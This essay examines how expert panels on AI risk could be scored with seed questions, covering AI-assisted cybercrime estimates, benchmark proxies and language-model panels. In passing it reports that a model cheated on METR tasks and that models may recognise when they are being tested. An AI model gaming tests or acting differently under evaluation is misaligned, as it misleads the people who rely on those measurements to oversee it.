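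Another way to limit the difficulty is to divide the subject, as the school panel did when it asked only about contacts. *Epidemiological modeling of SARS-CoV-2 in white-tailed deer* used two groups with 11 experts in all, one for the virus and one for the behaviour of wild and captive deer. It followed the IDEA protocol, in which seed questions are optional. Analysts could draw domain seeds for the deer group from decades of wildlife research, but seeds for the virus group would have to come from research on a virus known for only a few years. Separate groups can also be scored separately, so a deer specialist does not lose influence for misjudging a virus.

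Experts have little time to spare during an outbreak. McAndrew and Reich advise keeping surveys to a short list of important questions, and suggest that forecasts might improve if experts could explain their reasoning to each other and work with trained forecasters. Every seed question takes up part of that short list. One solution is to score experts beforehand, as Tadini and colleagues proposed for volcanoes. Seasonal influenza would provide new questions each winter, with answers within weeks, and health agencies could keep the scores on file. But those scores would be for a familiar disease, and nobody can check how well they apply to a new one until it arrives.

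## How panels on AI have checked their experts, 2021 to 2026

No published panel on the capabilities or risks of AI seems to have scored its experts with the classical model. The best-known panels report no such scores, but one may have escaped notice because this work is scattered across preprints and project reports. The closest case with human experts is in cybersecurity. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used the classical model to score security specialists, then used their judgments to estimate the probability of attacks. One seed question asked how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the previous year.

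Researchers on AI risk worry about how far to trust their experts. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call expert elicitation crucial for new AI capabilities and misuse, where no historical data exist, but warn that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, adds that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

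### Agreement in place of scores

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) considered the classical model and chose another method. Its project on AI and the future of skills asked computer scientists whether current AI could answer questions from tests written for people, such as the 113 questions in the OECD's survey of adult skills. In a chapter on the project's methods, Baret, Révai and colleagues acknowledge that performance weights account for differences in expertise, but object that valid weights are hard to obtain and that testing experts may alienate them. For both points they cite two 2015 articles by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who also co-wrote the chapter.

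The project used a modified Delphi method with a core group of 10 to 15 experts. They answered a survey, then discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting. The organizers invited them to revise their ratings afterwards, but the experts did not go back to the survey. The organizers treated consensus as a sign of good data, but the ratings never reached it, even after the instructions were rewritten several times. In discussion, the experts mostly agreed about what AI could do, but some had rated a system built for the exact questions in the test, and others had rated the broader skill the questions were meant to represent.

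These target questions were unusually easy to check. No one knows whether a dormant volcano will erupt, but analysts could have run existing AI systems on a sample of the test questions and scored the experts against the results. The check would have been slightly less conclusive in the early rounds, when the instructions asked experts to imagine a system that a team had spent a year and $1 million preparing. That system might have answered questions that existing ones failed, so only an existing system's success would have settled a question.

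The project eventually started using benchmark results directly, because the experts had been basing their ratings on benchmarks. Baret and colleagues would keep expert judgment for areas without direct measures, which are also the areas where analysts have the least evidence for scoring experts.

The project also shows why organizers hesitate to add questions. The team approached about 170 experienced computer scientists for a larger survey, and 18 completed it. Offering €800 helped, and offering co-authorship as well helped more.

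The largest of the recent panels also did not score its experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 categories of risk from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming organizations and governments carried on as before, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

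To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Saeri and colleagues concede that these specialists have no track record as forecasters and may be less well calibrated than people who have one. They reasonably chose specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but seed questions could have shown which specialists were well calibrated. Seed questions would have been available at least for risks such as cybercrime, which Saeri and colleagues note have precedents that can partly anchor an estimate.

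SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, came closer to the procedures of the hazard panels. It built nine probabilistic models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI, and asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers in one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts assumed the attackers had a language model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They estimated how likely each step of the attack was to succeed, how many attackers there would be and how much damage a successful attack would do. For each quantity they gave a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the true value lay between the bounds.

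Answers in this form are easy to score. SaferAI also followed the IDEA protocol, but its account of the exercise includes no seed questions. Experienced forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. One scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

SaferAI plans to validate its models against real incidents but has not yet done so. Jackson and colleagues expect this to be hard. Estimates of damage from past attacks vary widely between sources, and as more criminals use AI without anyone noticing, analysts will no longer have a baseline of attacks carried out without it.

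### Forecasts that come due

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from May and June 2026. The institute puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters are the only people on these panels who were chosen for their scores on questions with known answers. Those questions were mostly about other subjects, so they resemble adjacent seeds. The institute reports the superforecasters as a separate group and does not give them extra weight.

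| Panel | Who answered | What they estimated | What stood in for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD ratings | 10–15 computer scientists | Whether current AI could answer questions from human tests | Agreement, in ratings and discussion |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Probability of five levels of harm from 24 risks by 2030 | Credentials, and feedback between rounds |
| SaferAI ransomware study | 9 cybersecurity experts | Number, success and damage of attacks with AI help | Discussion between two rounds |
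| LEAP, ninth survey | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Catastrophes, cybercrime losses, government action | Comparison between groups, and later outcomes |

Without scores, it is hard to choose between panels that give different answers. In the LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 62%, where "major" meant at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. From context, this second figure seems to be conditional on an event happening by 2050, which would make the overall chance by 2031 only about 16%. The panel of Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5%, even though its threshold for deaths was a million.

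The figures do not strictly contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy, and they report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. They also compared their results with forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose check, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

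LEAP has the advantage that some of its questions resolve soon, but one missed median would be weak evidence about its experts. Suppose a panel's median forecast for the best score on a benchmark is 20%, and a model then scores 35%. Of two experts who both forecast 20%, one whose range went up to 40% was suitably cautious, while one whose range stopped at 25% was too confident. Analysts would need each expert's range to score them.

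Several such misses would also add less evidence than their number suggests, because they may all come from one mistake, as with errors in forecasting an epidemic's weekly case counts. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will probably guess too low on every benchmark.

Some LEAP questions are hard to score because the forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses until 2030. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI will publish its 2026 figure long before 2030, but strictly speaking, nobody will know until 2030 which forecast to compare it with.

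The survey also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the models had already been released, so an expert who had correctly expected governments to intervene within weeks gets no credit.

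Outcomes will hardly help to check experts on the most serious questions. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.08% and 1% will have almost identical Brier scores.

In a 2016 pilot, the OECD's earliest experts also forecast what AI would be able to do five years later, and the project returned to the same test in 2021. But the 2021 assessment was also an expert rating, so comparing the two shows whether experts agree over time but not whether they were right.

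### Benchmark results as proxies

Human panels are slow, and few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore discussed using language models as simulated experts, but some objected that nobody had shown the method works. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, which is also the closest that research on AI risk has come to an argument for seed questions.

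In one procedure, five copies of a language model each receive a different professional role, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence officer. Each copy gives an estimate with its reasons, another copy summarizes the answers anonymously, and the five then revise their estimates. They mainly estimate quantities from SaferAI's studies, such as the probability that an attacker with a certain AI model succeeds in writing malware.

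Lorenz and Fritz explain that no event can verify such an estimate, because it is a rate under stated assumptions and any single attack is compatible with many different rates. They therefore look for conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. One is accuracy on "verifiable proxies", which are similar questions whose answers are known. The other is sensitivity to evidence: estimates should improve when the panel receives relevant information and get worse without it.

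The proxies were the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. In CyberGym, agents try to exploit 1,507 software vulnerabilities. BountyBench uses 40 real cases in which companies paid for the discovery of a flaw, and has separate success rates for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. Lorenz and Fritz left out one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others.

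The estimates from the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining results. The correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. On BountyBench, much of the correlation arose because the estimates reflected that agents repair flaws more easily than they find them. Within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

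Memory does not seem to explain the models' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the Cybench results with no other information, their errors were about three to four times as large. In the terms of the hazard panels, the proxies were retrodictions that the "experts" had mostly not seen.

In their sensitivity test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, and the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values are expected when one result is left out at a time, because removing the best agent lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near the average guesses lowest for the best agent. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement, and describing the benchmarks hardly helped. The proxies therefore tested mainly whether the panel knew which AI models are stronger. In one published explanation, the panelist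 placed an agent at about 30% because its model was weaker than one that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%.

This is interpolation, and the important questions about AI risk require extrapolation, which panels may do less accurately. On the CyberGym proxy, the estimates were furthest off when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen.

### How the proxies compare with seed questions

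Like the founders of the classical model, Lorenz and Fritz cannot check the target estimates, so they test the estimator on related questions that can be checked. Both groups accept that a good result does not prove the target estimates right. The classical model uses the results to weight panelists, whereas Lorenz and Fritz give panelists equal influence and use the results to decide whether their method is fit for use at all. Their framework does not specify how large an error would count as failure.

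Their main scores rate the panel's best estimates, whereas the classical model scores ranges. The panelists' ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, though Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as confidence intervals. Suppose an expert gave 5–95% ranges for twenty seed questions and only eight contained the true value, with the misses split evenly above and below the ranges. The expert's statistical accuracy would be about 0.000001, compared with 0.62 if sixteen ranges had contained the true value. So for at least one of the benchmarks, a panel with excellent best estimates would probably have received almost no weight in an elicitation on volcanoes.

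On SaferAI's probability questions, the models' estimates were close to the human experts'. In one study, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. But on questions about quantities, the models diverged. In one, the experts started from ten criminal groups and estimated how many there would be if attackers had the most capable AI in the study. The human median was 30, while GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's estimated 175.

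The two models had scored almost equally well on the proxies, so their scores gave no sign that their answers to one target would differ more than sixfold. All the proxies were percentages, while that target was a count. The models' answers also diverged for distant dates when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation with them. For 2300 on the hotter path, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

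Proxies are no better than seed questions at revealing that panelists have misread the target question. According to SaferAI's worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a ransom when one is paid, but four of the five panelists in each model's panel started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. One of Opus's panelists had read the question correctly, but lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that the estimate was an outlier.

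Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, every panelist started close to $550,000. Model panels have an advantage here because they are inexpensive to rerun. All of Lorenz and Fritz's published runs together cost about $530, whereas an organizer can rarely reconvene a human panel to fix one sentence.

Panels could go further and use the proxies to set weights. *Scalable Delphi* offers some reason to try, because the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of professional role did, and one of the five models tested was clearly worse on Cybench. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports an experiment that used Cooke's method to weight language models by their answers to seed questions. When the researchers added deliberately unreliable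 members to the panel, majority voting deteriorated quickly and Cooke's weights held up best. But such members are much easier to detect than small differences between competent experts, and the subjects included biology, business and economics rather than AI risk.

Lorenz and Fritz could not have tried such weights on the ice-sheet questions, because the sixteen seed questions from 2018 are not public. They used equal weights to pool the models' answers and, for comparison, those of human experts. They did not put their benchmark questions to any human experts, so the experts in that comparison remain unscored.

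## Choosing seed questions for AI by the hazard panels' reasoning

The best seeds on the hazard panels drew on the same evidence the experts would use for the targets, and analysts can look for seeds on AI the same way. Suppose a panel meets in late 2026 to estimate how much damage AI-assisted cybercrime will do in the United States in 2029. SaferAI's models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), calculate this kind of yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and the harm a successful attack does.

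The analysts must first decide which number will count as the answer. An obvious candidate is the yearly count of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The 2025 count was the first to include a figure for AI. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion in total. The FBI warns that the AI figure may be too low, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* infers that most victims cannot tell when a criminal has used AI.

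If the target is the FBI's AI figure for 2029, the answer will be known in about April 2030, but the figure will partly measure how often victims notice AI. The total damage is closer to what officials want to know, but nobody will ever measure it. The difference could be large. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives an estimate of $150 billion for all online fraud against Americans, reported or not, compared with the reported $20.9 billion. The seeds below assume that the analysts choose the FBI's figure.

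### Four seeds for one target

The table gives one AI counterpart for each kind of seed question that the hazard panels used or recommended. The percentages and the ratio come from arithmetic on the FBI's published figures.

| Kind of seed | Hazard precedent | Seed for AI-assisted cybercrime | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement due soon | The kind preferred in the briefing for the 2018 ice-sheet panels | Losses in complaints that refer to AI, 2026 | Due about April 2027 |
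| Unfamiliar combination of past data | How far trimming the extremes shrank a range of silica contents at Santorini | Average loss per complaint that refers to AI, divided by the average for all complaints, 2025 | 1.9 |
| Comparable system elsewhere | Height of the Hunga Tonga tsunami, for the Kolumbo panel | Share of investment-fraud losses that involved cryptocurrency, 2025 | 83% |
| Earlier episode of the same system | Past lava eruptions of Piton de la Fournaise | Growth in investment-fraud losses, 2023 to 2025 | 89% |

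The measurement due soon is the strongest of the four because it is the same quantity as the target, three years earlier, and the same office will count it. The FBI's 2025 figures came out on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so a panel that meets in late 2026 would wait about half a year for its scores. When the panel meets, most of the 2026 losses will have happened, but nobody will have published the total. Hanea and Nane's imagined question about vaccination figures had the same advantage. But this is only one seed, and a panel needs fifteen or so. The analysts could ask separately about investment fraud, romance scams and other crimes, though the answers would tend to rise and fall together.

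Analysts could also use experiments as seed questions, by having each expert forecast a trial's result before it comes out. Jackson and colleagues describe trials in which novice hackers try to complete a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model. The trials measure how much the model helps, and Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the estimates in risk models. Such a trial is a small version of the experiment that would answer a target question but is too large to run, and it bears directly on the probability that an attack succeeds. Forecasting the trials would also help with a question that Jackson and colleagues leave open, whether skilled general forecasters can judge how much an AI model helps with a specific step of an attack. General forecasters and security specialists could answer the same questions about the same trial.

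Aspinall's argument that a seed should test reasoning, not scholarship, supports seeds that combine past data. For example, the average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that referred to AI and $20,700 in all complaints. An expert who has seen the total losses for both groups probably hasn't divided them by the numbers of complaints. To estimate the ratio of the two averages, the expert must consider whether criminals use AI mainly for many small frauds or for a few large ones, and in which cases victims notice it. That judgment is also useful for questions about 2029.

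The same figures yield more seed questions. iTnews gives AI-related losses of $632 million for investment fraud, over $30 million for fraudulent business emails and over $19 million for romance scams. These are about 7%, 1% and 2% of the FBI's totals for the three crimes. All of these questions are retrodictions, so a facilitator would have to be present.

Cryptocurrency is a reasonable comparable system for AI because fraudsters also adopted it within a few years. This seed borrows the Kolumbo argument that if experts reason from other cases, analysts should test what they know about those cases. The argument applies here only if the AI panel thinks about cryptocurrency when estimating the spread of AI. Volcanologists have a global database of submarine eruptions and broadly agree on which volcanoes resemble each other, but AI specialists have no such agreement about which technologies resemble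 AI. Cryptocurrency gave criminals a way to receive money, whereas AI helps them persuade victims and write malicious software, so an expert could understand cryptocurrency very well and misjudge AI. Analysts could ask the experts beforehand which precedents they consider relevant and write seeds about those.

A seed question about the earlier growth of investment fraud involves the same victims, the same reporting system and some of the same criminals as the target question. An expert who knows how quickly reported losses can nearly double has a useful baseline. But if AI changes who commits fraud or how often, this seed favours people who expect the old pattern to continue. Tadini and colleagues saw the same weakness at Piton de la Fournaise, where long experience of typical eruptions may have misled local experts about an unusual one.

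### Changing systems and one-off events

Even a well-chosen seed is useful only if something stays the same between the seed and the target. For ice and magma, the physical laws stay the same. Snow in Iceland in 2010 and snow in Greenland in 2100 melt according to the same physics, so understanding one should help a glaciologist judge the other. No such law connects fraud in 2026 to fraud in 2029. Jackson and colleagues write that attackers and defenders both change their practices from month to month, and that one representative attack might not describe even a single year. Benchmarks change as well, and participants in their workshop worried that models reach the top of a test or recognize when they are being tested. Once the leading models score close to 100%, next month's score is a poor seed because every expert will be able to predict it.

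In one respect, AI differs less from the hazards than it seems to. The laws of physics were also the same for ice shelves before and after collapse, but nobody could say how a collapse would go. The remaining difference is that glaciologists can rely on a large part of their problem being well understood, and AI has no equivalent.

How much this matters depends on what a seed score measures. If it mainly measures knowledge of a subject, scores on AI will go out of date as quickly as the knowledge does. If it measures how well people know the limits of their knowledge, the scores could last longer, because a cautious expert will give wide ranges for an unfamiliar technology too. The tests on other panels support the second possibility, since they found that some experts are consistently better than others at giving ranges, but those tests only compared seeds from the same session. A person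 may give good ranges for the next six months and much too narrow ones for the next three years. Testing three-year forecasts would take seed questions about the losses three years ahead, and their answers would arrive no earlier than the target's.

Many questions about AI also concern events that happen once or not at all, such as an attack that shuts down a national power grid. The ice-sheet panels and, for the most part, the disease panels asked for quantities. Volcano panels asked for many probabilities of single events, but their seed questions didn't test how well experts judge such probabilities. AI panels would have a worse version of this problem. On Montserrat, 110 forecasts resolved because the committee met for years beside an active volcano, but the gravest AI events have no such record. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid until someone checks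 it against outcomes, yet the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes. They add that near misses, which might have served as substitutes, are poorly documented.

Analysts could write seeds about smaller events, such as whether a named type of attack will occur by June. Each would resolve as yes or no, so experts would give probabilities instead of the ranges used in the classical model, and analysts would compute Brier scores. Suppose an expert gives 5% to each of twenty such events and one happens. The forecasts were about right, but twenty events are too few to clearly distinguish this expert from one who gave 2% or 10% to each. To compare experts on rare events, a panel needs either hundreds of resolved questions or more common events, which are less like the target.

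### Disputed answers

A seed question is useful only if the analysts and the experts will accept its answer. Some AI measurements fail this test. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, publishes each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

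Suppose an expert had given 8, 20 and 60 hours for this quantity. If the true value is 11.3 hours, it falls within the expert's range. If it is either of the other figures, it lies above the range. An expert whose counts on eight seeds were 1, 3, 3, 1 with the 11.3-hour figure would have counts of 1, 2, 3, 2 with either of the others, and the accuracy score would fall from 0.69 to 0.19. The expert's weight would shrink to about a quarter of its size because of a decision about cheating that the expert had no part in.

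The analysts can prevent this by stating in the question which counting convention METR must use. The expert would then forecast a model's performance under one convention, which is a fair test if the target uses the same convention, but damage from cybercrime is a target that doesn't. For an attacker, a model that finishes a task by an unauthorized shortcut has still finished it, so the largest of the three figures may be the most relevant, even though it is the worst measure of how well the model works without such shortcuts.

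The crime figures also have weaknesses. Reported losses doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years, but an FBI agent quoted in WMAR's *You're on a hit list* said that "some of that may be new reporting". A forecaster who expected crime to grow slowly could be right and still miss the figure if more victims came forward. Jackson and colleagues report that the common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it. The AI label may also mean something different by 2029. If criminals use AI as routinely as email, the label could apply to almost every complaint, or victims could stop mentioning AI.

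Hazard seeds had this trouble too, as the ambiguous question about Hunga Tonga's sulphur dioxide showed. But the volcano and ice panels could mostly choose seeds from published measurements that later changes of definition would not affect.

### Seeds with a common cause

Benchmark results are the easiest AI seeds to collect because new ones appear every month. They also tend to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

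Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, finds that if the answers to different seed questions share a cause, a single surprise that affects them all can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. In Calleo's simulations, as many as 68% of experts whose percentiles were exactly right scored below 0.05, when 5% should have.

Calleo expresses the loss as an effective number of seeds, meaning the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information. For the usual 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, if the correlation between any two seeds is at least $\rho$, the effective number cannot exceed

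$$N_{\text{eff}}<\frac{3.684}{\rho},$$

however many questions the analysts ask. The correlation here is between the surprises, after allowing for what the expert already knew. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is about 15. With 0.5, which seems possible for benchmarks that test similar skills, it is about seven. Calleo estimates that in three panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

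The simplest correction is to reduce the statistic behind the accuracy score in proportion to the loss from dependence among the seeds. Calleo shows that this is the same as lowering the "power" of the test, which Aspinall did on Montserrat so that stakeholders would accept the weights. An AI panel could therefore base the power on an estimate of the dependence among its seeds rather than on what looks tolerable. That estimate is uncertain, and Calleo finds that conclusions about individual experts depend on how the analysts describe the dependence.

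### Two experts and two sets of seeds

The hardest choice is which subject the seeds should cover. Damage from AI-assisted crime depends on what AI models can do and on how criminals and victims behave, and few people know both well. Suppose a panel includes expert A, a researcher who builds and tests AI models, and expert B, who analyzes online fraud. The organizers have written eight seeds about benchmark scores and eight about adoption, such as the share of romance-scam losses that involve AI.

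On the benchmark seeds, the true values fall into A's four intervals 0, 4, 4 and 0 times. The statistic is $16\ln(0.5/0.45)\approx1.69$, which gives an accuracy score of 0.64. On the adoption seeds, A's counts are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so six of eight true values lie outside the ranges. The statistic is then

$$16\left(0.75\ln 7.5+0.25\ln 0.278\right)\approx19.1,$$

and the score is about 0.0003. Expert B has the reverse pattern. The table gives the scores according to which seeds the organizers use.

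| Seeds used for the scores | Expert A (AI models) | Expert B (online fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.0003 |
| Eight on adoption | 0.0003 | 0.64 |
| All sixteen | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Eight on benchmarks, counted as four independent seeds | 0.84 | 0.02 |

With benchmark seeds alone, A gets about 2,400 times as much weight as B if their information scores are equal, and differences in information are too small to change this. Allowing for dependence reduces the ratio to about 36 to one, but B still has almost no influence. If A's median for 2029 is $12 billion and B's is $3 billion, the panel will publish A's figure after the benchmark seeds and B's after the other set.

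Scoring A and B on all sixteen seeds treats them equally, but only by making both look like mediocre judges of everything. Each has counts of 3, 5, 5, 3 and a score below 0.05, so a panel with a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude them both, though each is excellent on half of the problem.

A better solution is to score the experts separately for each part of the target, which Murray and colleagues' four factors make possible. Trials and benchmarks would supply the seed questions for the probability that an attack succeeds, and crime statistics would supply those for the number of attackers and the harm they do. A would then have most of the weight on the probability of success, and B on the number of attackers and the harm. This extends Hanea and Nane's advice to run separate panels for separate disciplines.

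The division also shows where seeds are most needed. In Murray and colleagues' study, the nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the probabilities of success. Benchmarks have little to do with attacker numbers, attempts or damage. A panel that scored its experts on benchmarks because the results are plentiful would mainly test them on the factor they already agreed on most.

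Scoring by parts has two drawbacks. Fifteen seeds for each of four factors would make sixty questions, more than busy experts are likely to answer. The factors are also connected, since attacks that succeed more often attract more attackers, and seeds on single quantities don't test how well experts judge those connections.

The two experts' scores are invented, and real patterns may be less extreme. Nobody knows how common such reversals are among AI experts, because no published panel seems to have scored the same people on both subjects. Until one does, organizers should at least settle which seeds to use, and which subject each belongs to, before they see any answers. Otherwise they could choose the seeds that favour the expert they agree with.

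### Whether to score experts on AI at all

Anyone who accepts Cooke's argument for empirical control has a reason to score AI experts anyway, because checking the experts matters more when there is less evidence about the answers. SaferAI's protocol, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), has experts answer in four steps intended to reduce overconfidence, but without seed questions the organizers cannot tell whether the steps worked on their panel. Murray and colleagues found that the experts varied greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty, and a panel with no scores has to treat them all as equally reliable.

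Imperfect seed questions are also easier to defend if the alternative is choosing experts by reputation. A researcher's missing six of eight answers about near-term adoption is relevant evidence, even if it proves little about 2029. But performance weighting can turn that modest evidence into an overwhelming difference in weight, as in the example, and make the result look scientifically authoritative. Readers of a weighted forecast may not learn that one person supplied nearly all of it.

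Others might use the scores without turning them into weights. Cooke and Goossens accept an equally weighted pool if the pool itself is acceptably accurate on the seeds, and Lorenz and Fritz use their benchmark proxies only to judge whether a method is fit for use. Analysts could also exclude the experts with the worst scores and weight the rest equally. This is less cautious than it sounds, because excluding low scorers accounted for most of the change in the forecast on the 2018 ice-sheet panels. In the example, a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude A or B depending on the subject of the seeds, just as weighting would.

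Reporting the scores beside the equally weighted answer avoids that. Readers would see that A did well on benchmarks and badly on adoption, and that B did the opposite, and could decide how far to trust each expert on each part of the problem. But an official who needs one number must weight the experts informally. Experts may also dislike having their scores published, though the ice-sheet analysts dealt with this by identifying experts by number.

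A more basic doubt is whether experts should give probabilities at all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star might be 1/3. But it could be as low as 1/6 if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6 if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility, and proposes that officials ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, as well as how likely one is.

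In his framework, an expert's answer has three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If an expert's answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0) and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the first two parts shrink to 0.06 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.7 becomes ignorance. The Belief in a catastrophe is then 6% and its Plausibility 76%.

The classical model instead lowers an unreliable expert's weight relative to the others, and the weights always add up to one. If every member of the panel is a poor judge of the subject, the model still produces a distribution from their answers, and the client can see the problem only in the pooled expert's low score on the seeds. In Lohn's framework, the panel's poor reliability would appear in the answer itself, as a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility, which is an advantage for a subject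 on which perhaps nobody is a good judge.

Lohn's method leaves analysts with choices that matter as much as the choice of seeds. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, his worked examples give a combined Belief ranging from 3% to 32% and a Plausibility ranging from 4% to 100%, depending on what the analyst assumes about the rest of each expert's certainty and on the rule for combining the two experts' judgments. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results. He hopes AI catastrophes will remain too rare to show which approach is more accurate, and he considers clear communication a better reason than accuracy for moving beyond probability.

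The disagreement is narrower for cybercrime. Lohn writes that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics, so methods designed for randomness often suit them. On that reasoning, experts could give probabilities for the 2029 losses, and analysts could score the experts on the 2026 losses. His doubts apply mainly to events without precedent, for which he cites a group of sceptics who put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts who put it at 25%. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. Questions about next year's fraud losses would not show which group was right about such arguments.

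Lohn's framework needs a figure for each expert's reliability, and the 30% in his example is only an assumption. Seed questions are one of the few ways to base such a figure on evidence. Analysts could start from the share of true values that fell inside the expert's ranges, rather than from the accuracy score, which is a p-value and does not measure how much an expert knows. They would still have to decide how much of that reliability carries over from questions about fraud to questions about catastrophe.
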